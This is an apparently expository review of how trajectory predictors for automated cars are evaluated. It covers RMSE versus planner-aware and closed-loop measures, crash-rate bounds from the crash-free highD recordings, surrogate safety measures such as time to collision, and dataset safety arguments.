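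Overall error can fall even when predictions of rare events get worse. Published errors for sudden braking are scarce, so this example is hypothetical. If 1% of windows contain sudden braking, a small improvement in the other 99% can outweigh a larger error in that 1%.

| | Steady driving (99%) | Sudden braking (1%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3.0 m | 12.0 m | 3.22 m |
| New model | 2.5 m | 18.0 m | 3.07 m |

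The new model's overall RMSE is 5% lower, enough for a new best result in many papers, but its error in sudden braking is 50% higher. RMSE gives large errors extra weight. Mean distance error does not, and by that measure the new model would look 14% better.

The mixture of cases matters just as much when a model predicts which manoeuvre will follow. On I-80, Asamoah and colleagues' model correctly identified 96% of lane-keeping cases, 91% of left changes and 95% of right changes. If these rates held for 1,000 vehicles in ordinary traffic, 50 of which were about to change lane, the model would identify about 46 of the 50. It would also predict a lane change for about 37 of the 950 vehicles that stayed in their lane, so about 45% of its lane-change predictions would be false alarms. In the paper's own test, where lane changes are much more common, the figure was 13 to 16%. The failures that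 Asamoah and colleagues illustrate are false alarms in which vehicles drifted slightly to one side but stayed in their lane.

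## Does a lower prediction error make a car drive more safely?

An automated car is travelling at 30 m/s in the left lane of a three-lane highway. Another car is 20 m ahead in the middle lane at 25 m/s, and it stays there for the next 5 seconds. One predictor places it 3.7 m too far to the left after 5 seconds, in the automated car's lane, and another places it 3.7 m too far to the right. Both squared errors are 13.7 m², so the two predictions contribute equally to RMSE. With the first prediction, the planner has to slow the automated car down, because it would reach the other car in 4 seconds, while with the second the automated car drives past without slowing.

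If the other car does pull out but the predictor predicted that it would stay in the middle lane, the error is again 3.7 m. This time the automated car keeps its speed while the other car enters its lane. Equal errors can therefore lead to needless braking, no change, or a crash. Negative log-likelihood has the same limitation, because it also does not depend on where the automated car is.

### Measures that take the planner into account

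In *Beelines* (2020), Shridhar, Ma and colleagues at Uber's self-driving division proposed separate measures for missed dangers and needless braking. They start with a large set of simple paths that the automated car could take. For each position along a path, they check whether another road user was really there and whether the predictions would have made the car stop before reaching it. The safety measure is the share of the reachable space where the car would have met a road user without warning. The comfort measure is the share of the free space that the predictions blocked. Both give more weight to positions the car is more likely to reach.

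In an example with one path and three equally likely positions, suppose a vehicle is in the second position and the predictor misses it. The third position does not count because the car cannot get past the vehicle. One of the two remaining positions is dangerous, so the safety score is 0.5. If the predictor instead places a vehicle in the second position and the real one is in the third, the car stops in time and the safety score is 0, but the comfort score is 0.5 because the predicted vehicle blocks one of the two free positions.

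To test the safety measure, the team took 99 difficult scenes from real driving, in which labellers had marked 145 road users as likely to interact with the car. They weakened a predictor by shortening its predicted paths, then used it to drive a simulated car through the scenes. Eighteen scenes ended unsafely, and these involved 27 of the marked road users. When the team ranked road users by the safety measure, 4 of the worst 10 and 7 of the worst 20 were among those 27. Both shares were clearly higher than in a ranking by displacement error at 3 seconds.

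The predictor forecast that one pedestrian would continue along the pavement, but the pedestrian stepped into the street. Among pedestrians and cyclists, this case ranked 9th worst by the safety measure but 120th by displacement error, because the step covered little distance. A cyclist who rode off the road, away from the car, ranked 3rd worst by displacement error and 108th by the safety measure. The test provides limited evidence, because the predictor was deliberately weakened and may fail in unusually obvious ways, and because six of the ten cases ranked worst did not lead to an unsafe outcome.

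Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, kept the ordinary error measures but gave more weight to errors that affect planning. Their method has four steps:

1. Define a cost that is low when the automated car's path is good. In their demonstration, it is a weighted sum of the squared distance to the goal, the steering and acceleration effort, and the closeness to other vehicles' current and predicted positions.
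2. Learn the weights from examples of driving, by finding values for which no small change to the example paths would lower the cost.
3. Calculate how strongly the cost changes when a predicted position shifts slightly. This is the prediction's planning sensitivity, $g$.
4. Multiply the ordinary error by a weight that depends on the sensitivity.

In their worked example, the weight is

$$w = 1 + \max(0,\; g_{\text{predicted}} - g_{\text{recorded}}).$$

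Two vehicles approach each other head-on, and the recorded future has a sensitivity of 0.57. One prediction veers into the automated car's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90. The other steers away and has a sensitivity of 0.21. Both have an average displacement error of 0.075. Their weights are 1.33 and 1.00, so the weighted errors are 0.100 and 0.075. (The paper describes the first as 25% higher, but it is 33% higher.)

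This formula raises the penalty for false alarms but not for missed dangers. When a prediction wrongly shows another vehicle staying out of the automated car's way, its sensitivity is lower than that of the recorded future, so its weight stays at 1. The missed cut-in in the highway example would therefore count no more than it does in an unweighted error. Using the absolute difference between the two sensitivities would fix this and give weights of 1.33 and 1.36 in the head-on case. The cost function in the demonstration was also learned from 64 simulated runs of a collision-avoidance program, not from real traffic. Ivanovic and Pavone present the demonstration as a proof of concept, and *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) extends the method to errors in detecting vehicles.

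*LMR* (2023) proposes a simpler option, a miss rate that assigns the predicted and recorded end positions to lane segments and measures the distance between them along the lanes. This distinguishes a sideways error into another lane from an equally large error along the same lane, but it does not account for which lane the automated car is in. A later survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), still called for measures that penalise hazardous errors more than harmless ones.

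### Errors on a recording and errors while driving

All these measures still use fixed recordings. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* examined what happens when the car acts on the predictions. The researchers trained predictors on traffic from a simulator called SUMMIT and measured their average displacement error on a fixed dataset from the same simulator (the static error). They then used eight of the predictors to drive a simulated car with two planners, in 50 scenarios each, and measured this error again during the drives (the dynamic error). Their driving score combined safety, average speed and smoothness. For safety, they counted every moment when the car was within 1 m of another road user, because the better planner rarely caused collisions.

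The static error had no significant relationship with the driving score for either planner. With the more sophisticated planner, driving scores tended to be higher when the predictor's static error was larger, though the researchers attribute no meaning to this. The dynamic error was much more strongly related to the driving score, and lower errors went with higher scores, as expected. The researchers estimate that using the dynamic error removes 77% of the mismatch between prediction error and driving performance for the simple planner and 70% for the sophisticated one.

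The two errors differ because each predictor leads the car into different situations. If a predictor often predicts cut-ins that do not happen, the car keeps slowing down, other drivers overtake it, and the predictor must then forecast overtaking vehicles that are not in the recording. Differences in traffic between training and testing cannot explain the mismatch here, because both used the same simulator.

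Considering several predicted paths instead of one removed 70% of the mismatch for the simple planner. This effect overlaps with the one behind the 77% figure, so the two percentages don't add up to a total. The dynamic error also has limited practical use, because researchers can't calculate it from NGSIM or highD. They need a simulation, and once they have built one, they can measure the driving directly.

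Computing speed also mattered. One experiment tested the sophisticated planner both in real time and with about 30 times as long for each decision.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Driving score, real time | Driving score, extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| LaneGCN (uses a map) | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbours, with surrounding traffic | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.677 |

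With extra computing time, this planner performs slightly better using the LSTM than using constant velocity. In real time it performs much worse with the LSTM, because it needs many predictions for each decision and the LSTM takes longer to produce each one. RMSE does not measure prediction speed or its effect on driving.

### What would perfect predictions achieve?

*Closing the Loop* tested predictors in 50 scenes, such as merges, lane changes and junctions, chosen because the automated car had to interact with someone. The researchers used two planners. The simple planner considers only the most probable path of each road user. The contingency planner prepares for several possible futures with plans that share the same first moments, so it can postpone choosing between them. The researchers also gave both planners the recorded futures of all other road users, which amounts to a perfect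 predictor because the traffic was replayed.

The table gives the average displacement error during the drives for the closest of six predicted paths, the share of scenes in which the car was at fault for a collision, and an overall driving score from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | Error | Collisions, simple planner | Score, simple planner | Collisions, contingency planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
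| Recorded futures | 0 m | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.18 m | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
| Simple motion rules | 1.52–2.93 m | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

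Even with perfect predictions, the simple planner caused a collision in 6 of the 50 scenes. Better prediction could not have prevented these collisions, because the predictions were already perfect, but switching to the contingency planner, which caused only one collision, prevented most of them.

Prediction error still mattered for the contingency planner. Its score was lowest with simple motion rules such as constant velocity, higher with every neural network, and highest with the recorded futures. But among the neural networks, a lower error did not reliably lead to a higher score. The planner scored higher with MTR-Mini than with MTR, although MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters and a slightly larger error. The researchers found that this planner continued to drive well until the average error exceeded about 1.3 m. Most improvements claimed on NGSIM and highD are only a few per cent, so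 they might make little difference to such a planner.

AutoBot's low scores with the simple planner may have another cause. Its predictions changed about twice as much from one moment to the next as those of the other full-size networks, so the planner had to keep revising its path. *What Truly Matters* found only a weak link between such changes and driving performance, so their effect seems to depend on the planner.

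*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) compares learned predictions, perfect predictions and no predictions in several existing planning systems. Perfect predictions brought no significant improvement over learned ones, but removing predictions made every system worse. A planner needs to anticipate other vehicles, but these planners gained little from additional accuracy.

### Can a lower error go with worse driving?

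In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) ran one planner with several predictors in 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes, a dataset of city driving. For each of three neural network predictors, they calculated the correlation between average displacement error and driving performance across the scenarios. They reversed the sign of the error, so a useful error measure should correlate positively with performance. The correlations were −0.34, −0.37 and −0.40, which means the car tended to drive worse in scenarios where the predictor was more accurate.

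This result compares scenarios rather than predictors, so it does not mean that a more accurate predictor makes a car drive worse. In a traffic jam, vehicles move so little that any prediction is nearly right, while the automated car makes slow progress and scores low on efficiency. That alone could produce a negative correlation. The separate results fit this explanation, because low error went with low efficiency (correlations of about −0.3) but had almost no relationship with collisions (0.02 to 0.12).

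Da and colleagues propose a score that rises with accuracy in simple scenes and with the spread of predicted paths in critical ones. A neural network rates how critical each scene is. The score correlated positively with overall driving performance for all three predictors, at 0.18 to 0.27. This is an improvement, but these correlations explain only 3 to 7% of the variation in performance.

Most other recent studies examine the path an automated car plans for itself, not its predictions of other vehicles. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that matching the path a human driver took and driving well are different tasks, and that improving one can worsen the other. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compiled published results for seven newer systems and reported a rank correlation of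 −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, which was not significant (p = 0.43). Recalculating the correlation from the paper's own table gives a weaker −0.14. But with seven systems, even a correlation of −0.7 would not be significant, so the result can't rule out a substantial relationship.

A score based on whether each planned path hits something, leaves the road or makes too little progress did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. The researchers also calculated this score from fixed recordings, so recordings can support a useful driving measure if it accounts for what lies in the car's way.

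Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked human reviewers to compare planned paths with an expert driver's path in 151 difficult scenes. The reviewers marked whether each planned path added a threat, such as moving towards a cyclist the expert had yielded to.

| Planner | Average displacement error over 5 s | Scenes with an added threat |
|---|---|---|
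| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% |

The planner closest to the expert's path added threats most often. The errors differ by only 7%, so the table mainly shows that small differences in displacement error don't reliably predict danger, not that a larger error is safer. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a similar reversal within one driving system. Plans from simulated drives that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 m from the human path, compared with 2.0 m for plans from completed drives.

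The percentages do not apply to predictions of other vehicles. If a planned path runs half a metre too close to a cyclist, the car will drive there unless it replans. But if a predictor places a neighbouring vehicle half a metre too far away, a planner that keeps a one-metre margin can still avoid it. The direction of the error matters in both cases, because half a metre can bring two road users closer together or further apart.

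### The case for displacement error

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) gives the strongest evidence that lower displacement error goes with better driving. The researchers trained a series of models that shared a design but differed in size and amount of training. As computing power increased, the models' displacement errors on recorded traffic fell. After brief additional training, the same models served as planners in 30-second simulated drives, where the number of failed drives also fell as computing power increased.

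They suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective. Any of these differences can affect driving without affecting displacement error, or the reverse. Within a single model family, a larger model probably improves both for the same reason. This supports using displacement error to check whether a new version of a model is better than the last, but not to choose between CS-LSTM and a transformer from another research group.

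The Waymo result is limited as evidence about safety, because a drive counted as failed if the car collided or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The two progress criteria measure similarity to the recorded drive, as displacement error does, so some agreement between failure rate and displacement error is expected regardless of safety. The study does not report collisions separately. The models also drove the car themselves instead of supplying predictions to a separate planner.

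The most relevant highway study is *Trajectory Prediction with Observations of Variable-Length for Motion Planning*, by Mozaffari, Alipour Sormoli and colleagues (2023). They used exiD, drone recordings of German motorway entrances and exits, to compare a constant-velocity model with their own transformer, POVL. At 5 seconds, POVL had an RMSE of 1.75 m and the constant-velocity model 2.82 m. They then gave each set of predictions, and the recorded future trajectories, to a planner that had to merge in place of 97 recorded vehicles.

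They measured safety by time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. They reported its inverse, so lower values mean safer driving.

| Predictions | All vehicles within 50 m | Vehicles within 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.204 per second | 0.150 per second |
| POVL | 0.186 per second | 0.121 per second |
| Recorded futures | 0.185 per second | 0.117 per second |

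POVL's advantage was 9% overall and 19% when other vehicles were within 3 m of the planned path, so on a highway, a large reduction in RMSE coincided with safer plans. The planner did almost as well with POVL's predictions as with the recorded futures, so a predictor with half POVL's error could hardly have improved its plans.

The evidence is still limited. With only two predictors, the study can't show whether RMSE would rank several good ones correctly. All 97 merges come from a single recording, each plan lasts only 5 seconds, and the paper reports no collisions.

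Da and colleagues argue that simple error measures are often sufficient where interaction is low, "such as highways". They built this assumption into their score but did not test it on highway data. The assumption is plausible for the steady traffic in most highway windows, where there is little a planner could get wrong.

However, assuming constant velocity also predicts well in those windows. Mozaffari and colleagues measured its RMSE on highD as 1.76 m at 5 seconds, which is lower than five of the six highD errors published for the learned models compared earlier, although the test sets differ. A neural network may therefore improve little on constant velocity where displacement error is a sufficient measure.

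Equal prediction errors can also have unequal consequences when one car simply follows another in the same lane. Suppose an automated car is 40 m behind another car, both are travelling at 30 m/s, and the car in front slows at 1 m/s² for 5 seconds. A predictor that assumes constant speed is wrong by 12.5 m at the end of the 5 seconds. If the automated car does not react, the gap has shrunk to 27.5 m by then and is closing at 5 m/s. A predictor that predicts this braking when it does not happen is also wrong by 12.5 m, but the automated car only slows down unnecessarily.

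Some highway driving also involves a lot of interaction, because merging, cutting in and braking at the end of a queue all depend on what other drivers do. Da and colleagues' method assesses each scene separately, so it could classify a merge as critical even on a highway. Their argument therefore supports using displacement error for quiet stretches of driving, but not for a whole dataset such as highD.

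*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) compares two ways of predicting the traffic around a simulated truck. One adjusts each vehicle's speed to the gap ahead of it, and the other assumes that each vehicle keeps a constant acceleration and stays in its lane. The researchers chose constant acceleration because its position errors were smaller at every step of the horizon. This is reasonable for steady traffic, but it doesn't account for vehicles cutting in from other lanes.

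Sun and colleagues also found some support for displacement error. Among a single planner's outputs, plans further from the expert's path were more likely to add a threat, and errors at 5 seconds were more informative than errors over 3 seconds. The relationship weakened when they compared planners. They had removed scenes in which the expert kept a constant velocity, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary highway driving.

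This appears to conflict with the finding by Da and colleagues that larger errors went with better driving across scenarios. But the two studies define good driving differently. Sun and colleagues counted threats, while Da and colleagues used an overall score that also includes travel time and comfort. The collision component of that score was almost unrelated to error. For a predictor's developers, the sensible use of displacement error is to find cases to examine. A 20 m error is worth checking, though it may involve a vehicle that was never going to come near the automated car.

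### How far can closed-loop tests be trusted?

Closed-loop tests are an alternative to displacement error, but their results depend on the simulated drivers. Many of these tests simulate drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula that never makes a vehicle change lanes. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces these drivers with a model trained on recorded traffic, which can change lanes and cut in. The table gives the driving scores, out of 100, on a set of difficult scenes.

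| Car controlled by | Formula-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, a learned planner | 60.3 | 73.4 |

Changing the traffic reverses the ranking of the two planners. With formula-based traffic, the rule-based planner scores higher than the human drivers whose trips were used to create the scenes. The learned traffic gives a more believable ranking, but that does not prove the traffic is realistic. It might give an advantage to planners trained on similar recordings, since both would have learned the same driving patterns.

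*Closing the Loop* tests every predictor against the same replayed traffic. But replayed vehicles do not react to the car being tested, as the rear-end collisions in *AETHER* showed. A predictor that makes the car slow down early for a possible cut-in can therefore look worse than it would in real traffic.

A closed-loop result also depends on both the predictor and the planner. In *Closing the Loop*, MTR-Mini had the second-highest collision rate with the simple planner but tied for the lowest with the contingency planner. Da and colleagues used only one planner, so their correlations might change with another. Testing every predictor with at least two planners would show which results depend on the planner.

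Many comparisons also rest on very few collisions. With 50 scenes, each collision adds 2 percentage points, so MTR's 8% represents four collisions and MTR-Mini's 2% represents one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true collision rates of 4% and 2%, researchers would need about 1,100 independent scenes for each predictor. Testing both predictors on the same scenes would probably reduce that number, but 50 would still be far too few.

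Overall driving scores vary for other reasons too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues note that the same system's score can change by about 5 points between runs in CARLA, a widely used simulator. Scores also depend on the scoring rules. The Hydra-NeXt system scored 65.9 when each episode of driving too slowly reduced its score, and 73.9 under rules that counted slow driving separately. A predictor that makes a car more cautious could therefore rise or fall in a ranking without any change in the car's collisions. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collision rates and displacement errors separately for every half second up to 6 seconds, rather than a combined score.

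To test whether a lower RMSE on highD means safer driving, researchers could retrain five or six published predictors on the same highD recordings and measure their RMSE on the same test set. They would then use each one to drive a simulated car through several hundred merges, cut-ins and sudden slowdowns, with two planners and two kinds of simulated traffic. Repeating the runs with a constant-velocity predictor and, in replayed traffic, with the recorded futures would show how much better prediction could improve the driving. If the order by RMSE matched the order by collisions and near misses in most of these combinations, there would be much stronger evidence that the usual highway test measures something that matters for safety.

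## How much can recordings of ordinary traffic say about crash risk?

Neither NGSIM nor highD appears to contain a real crash. The apparent collisions in NGSIM are tracking errors. In *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), Tenbrock, König and colleagues searched highD for situations to simulate and reported that it contains no accidents.

Crashes are so rare that a dataset the size of highD would probably contain none. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), puts the US rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or 382 including an estimate of unreported crashes. At the higher rate, one crash happens about every 421,000 km. The 45,000 km in highD would then contain 0.11 crashes on average, with a 90% chance of containing none. The true expected number was probably even lower, because the highD team filmed only motorways, by day and in calm, sunny weather.

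### The rule of three

A crash-free recording does put an upper limit on the crash rate. Suppose crashes happen independently, at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre. The chance of seeing none in $n$ kilometres is $(1-\lambda)^n$, which is almost exactly $e^{-\lambda n}$ when $\lambda$ is small. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a crash-free recording would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

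Statisticians call this the rule of three. For highD, it gives an upper bound of 3 crashes per 45,000 km, or one per 15,000 km. The next table compares this bound with US rates. The death rate is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimate for 2025, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles (NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026).

| Rate | One event per |
|---|---|
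| Upper bound on crashes from highD | 15,000 km |
| US crashes, with unreported ones | 421,000 km |
| US crashes, reported only | 847,000 km |
| US road deaths, 2025 | 146 million km |

The bound is 28 times the higher US crash rate, so highD cannot show that traffic at its six sites was safer than average American traffic. Showing that would require about 1.26 million km of recorded driving without a crash.

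Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to automated cars. They calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human traffic, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. That is nearly 10,000 times the distance recorded in highD. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need six weeks, but then thousands of cars would be on the road before anyone knew how safe they were.

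These distances are minimums. If one death occurs during the test, the distance needed for the same conclusion rises by 58%. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. The required distance also grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, and demonstrating a rate that low would take about 303 million miles without a death.

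The main problem is that people drove every kilometre in highD, and collecting more recordings like it would not change that. The bound of one crash per 15,000 km applies to human traffic on those roads in good weather. It does not apply directly to an automated car that uses a predictor, because no such car is in the recordings. If a predictor missed every cut-in in highD, the number of recorded crashes would still be zero. *From Cues to Horizons* cuts the recordings into 17 million windows, which provides more test cases for the predictor but adds no kilometres and no automated driving.

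### Turning recordings into simulated tests

Krajewski and colleagues made highD for a different kind of safety test, called scenario-based testing. Engineers look in the recordings for situations that challenge a car, such as another vehicle cutting in, and describe each with a few numbers. They then recreate the situation in a simulator, replacing one of the recorded vehicles with the automated car. The car's software controls how it drives, so the test can end in a crash even though the recording did not.

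UN Regulation No. 157 sets the rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed without continuous input from the driver. It lists six groups of tests, including following another vehicle, a cut-in and an obstacle in the lane, but leaves many of the exact speeds and distances to the testing organisation. In ConScenD, Tenbrock and colleagues set out to take realistic values from highD.

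Their software examined the traffic from each vehicle's viewpoint and noted every time another vehicle braked ahead or changed into its lane. For each cut-in, it stored both vehicles' speeds, the distance between them, the length of road the lane change took and a few other values. It inserted these into a template that the driving simulators CARLA and esmini can run.

The regulation at that time covered speeds up to 60 km/h, while most highD vehicles travel at 100 to 130 km/h. Tenbrock and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the car under test starts at 70 km/h or less, and only braking of at least 2 m/s². That left 136 cut-ins and 38 braking scenarios. (The paper also gives a total of more than 340, possibly because it counts the versions for the two simulators separately.)

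The braking scenarios are mild, reaching at most 3.3 m/s², whereas the regulation specifies 6 m/s². A car braking from 60 km/h stops in 42 m at 3.3 m/s² but in 23 m at 6 m/s², which leaves the car behind 19 m less road in which to react. highD contains harder braking, but mostly at higher speeds, and Tenbrock and colleagues found no case of a leading vehicle braking to a standstill. They also left out tests with a stationary vehicle in the lane, because highD has too few such cases.

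Amendments that took effect on 4 January 2023 have since raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an online record of the regulation. Most highD traffic now falls within the permitted range, so researchers could repeat the extraction without the 70 km/h filter and obtain far more scenarios. The data would still contain too little slow traffic to represent the queues that the regulation still covers.

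Recreated scenarios also differ slightly from the recorded ones. In ConScenD, the simulated vehicles' sideways positions differ from the recorded ones by an RMSE of 0.40 m in cut-ins, and the simulated lane changes tend to be a little gentler. This could make the test easier for a predictor that relies on early sideways movement.

A car that passes every recorded scenario has still not shown a low crash rate. If it handles all 136 cut-ins without a crash, the rule of three limits its failure rate in such cut-ins to 3/136, or 2.2%. They occur about once every 330 km in highD, so the limit on crashes from slow cut-ins is

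$$\frac{3}{136} \times \frac{136}{45{,}000 \text{ km}} = \frac{3}{45{,}000 \text{ km}},$$

or one per 15,000 km again. The number of cut-ins cancels out. The result now applies to the automated car and not to human drivers, which is a real gain, but it is no tighter.

Engineers can also vary the scenarios, for example by shortening the gap or making the other vehicle brake harder, and run thousands of versions to find where the car starts to fail. To turn the failures into a crash rate, they need to know how often each version happens on the road, and they cannot get this from highD for rare versions. The rule of three applies to any event missing from the data. For example, a leading vehicle could brake to a standstill as often as once per 15,000 km without appearing in highD, which is once a year for a car driven that far annually.

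### Time to collision and other stand-ins

Because crashes are rare, safety researchers have long counted dangerous moments instead. *PRISMA* (2023) describes the usual method, which defines a traffic conflict by a threshold on a measure of danger. Conflicts are far more frequent than crashes, and researchers use the number of conflicts to predict the number of crashes.

The best-known measure is time to collision, which Mozaffari and colleagues used in their merging test. For one vehicle following another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car at 30 m/s that is 24 m behind a lorry at 22 m/s has a time to collision of $24/(30-22) = 3$ seconds. This measure applies a constant-velocity prediction to both vehicles, so it doesn't account for later braking. If two cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 5 m, their time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes at 6 m/s²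 and the second driver does the same one second later, the cars collide 1.3 seconds after the front car starts braking.

Researchers can calculate time to collision for every vehicle in highD. To estimate crash risk from conflicts, they also need to know what share of conflicts end in a crash, which requires data that include crashes. Two American studies collected such data by recording volunteers' driving with instruments inside the car. The 100-Car study followed 100 vehicles for a year and about 2 million miles. SHRP2 recorded 3,150 volunteers between 2010 and 2012. In *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) count 1,942 crashes and 6,953 near-crashes in the SHRP2 data.

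SHRP2 covers about 80 million km (the highD paper prints "79.7 kilometers", evidently omitting "million") and has one crash per 41,000 km. That is about 20 times the reported US rate, largely because SHRP2 includes minor contacts that drivers would never report. At SHRP2's rate, highD would be expected to contain about one crash, so how much can be inferred from the lack of crashes in highD depends on what counts as a crash.

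*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well several measures separate dangerous sequences in these two studies from safe ones. Each measure triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The table shows the percentage of safe sequences that set off a false alarm, averaged over thresholds low enough to detect at least 90% of the dangerous sequences. Random alarms would give an average of 95%.

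| Measure | 100-Car | SHRP2 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, in two dimensions | 20% | 48% |
| Time between two vehicles passing the same point | 16% | 56% |
| Braking needed to avoid a collision | 16% | 55% |
| How unusual the gap is | 17% | 24% |
| Li and colleagues' learned score | 3% | 14% |

The first three measures give some information about crashes, but on SHRP2 they raise false alarms in about half of the safe sequences. Time to collision may do even worse than the table shows. The study lists a precision of zero for it at a detection rate of 80%, which suggests that no threshold caught 80% of the crashes.

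The learned score does best partly because Li and colleagues trained it on dangerous sequences from 100-Car. Its SHRP2 result is a fairer test, because they used no SHRP2 data in training. Even there, it raised false alarms in 14% of safe sequences, which would make a warning system unusable. The 100-Car comparison is also easier than real traffic, because the researchers excluded any safe sequence with braking harder than 1.5 m/s².

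The fourth measure, developed by Jiao and colleagues, makes good use of recordings such as highD. They trained a neural network on normal driving, including highD, to learn how much space drivers usually leave in a given situation. The measure rates a gap as risky if it is unusually small for that situation. Training required no crash data, yet the measure's false-alarm rate on SHRP2 crashes was about half that of time to collision. The training data included other recordings, so this result cannot be credited to highD alone. Li and colleagues object that unusual driving can be safe and common driving can be dangerous. On a busy motorway, for instance, tailgating may be so common that the measure does not rate it as risky.

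Another way to estimate risk is to replace the constant-velocity assumption with a learned trajectory predictor and check whether the predicted paths meet. Li and colleagues doubt that a more accurate predictor necessarily gives better risk estimates, because risk depends mostly on a few rare outcomes. They did not test this, because none of the measures they compared uses a trajectory predictor.

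### Predicting trajectories before crashes

*From Cues to Horizons*, published in June 2026, comes closer to a test, because it trains and evaluates trajectory predictors on both highD and SHRP2, which labels its sequences as safe, near-crash or crash. The study's own model first roughly estimates each vehicle's position 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds ahead. It uses these positions to calculate the risk along 100 typical paths, then learns how much weight to give the risk at each of the five moments. It gives more weight to the risk 5 seconds ahead in crash sequences and 1 second ahead in safe ones.

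The researchers retrained every model on each dataset. The table gives the RMSE at 4 seconds.

| Model | highD | SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|
| CS-LSTM | 2.07 m | 6.57 m |
| PiP | 1.53 m | 5.41 m |
| STDAN | 0.73 m | 6.06 m |
| HLTP | 0.71 m | 4.61 m |
| The study's own model | 0.51 m | 4.98 m |

STDAN's error is less than half of PiP's on highD but 12% higher than PiP's on SHRP2. The study's own model beats HLTP by 28% on highD but is 8% worse on SHRP2, although the paper states that it outperforms all other models. It has the lowest error on SHRP2 only when just the closest of six predicted paths counts. SHRP2 contains crashes, but it is also mostly urban and much smaller than highD, so the crashes are only one possible reason the models rank differently on the two datasets.

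The study also reports errors by level of risk. On highD, 0.16% of the cases fall into a group called "collision-in-5s". Since highD has no recorded crashes, this group presumably contains vehicles whose calculated paths would have met if nobody had reacted. The next table gives the final error of three versions of the model on highD, apparently for the closest of six paths.

| Version | No collision within 10 s (97.49%) | Collision within 5 s (0.16%) |
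|---|---|---|
| Uses only the risk at 5 seconds | 0.46 m | 0.62 m |
| Uses the risk at all five moments, without weights | 0.37 m | 0.77 m |
| Full model, with learned weights | 0.37 m | 0.62 m |

The second version's error is 20% lower than the first's in ordinary cases but 24% higher in the most dangerous group. A developer who looked only at the average error would choose the second version. The full model avoids this trade-off.

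On SHRP2, the corresponding group makes up 5% of the cases. The full model's final error for this group is 2.51 m, 6% lower than the 2.67 m for a version that ignores risk. The study does not test whether a planner using the better predictions would have avoided any of the crashes. The results also provide little evidence about motorways, which account for under 6% of accidents according to Jiao and colleagues.

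### What a safety argument asks of a dataset

A manufacturer that wants to put an automated car on the road has to argue that the car is acceptably safe and back each claim with evidence. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reviews what this means for data, following ISO/PAS 8800, a standard on the safety of AI in road vehicles. In this approach, engineers start from a safety goal, derive what the AI component must do, and from that derive measurable requirements for the dataset. They keep evidence that the data meet each requirement. The paper's main example is perception, but the same steps work for a predictor.

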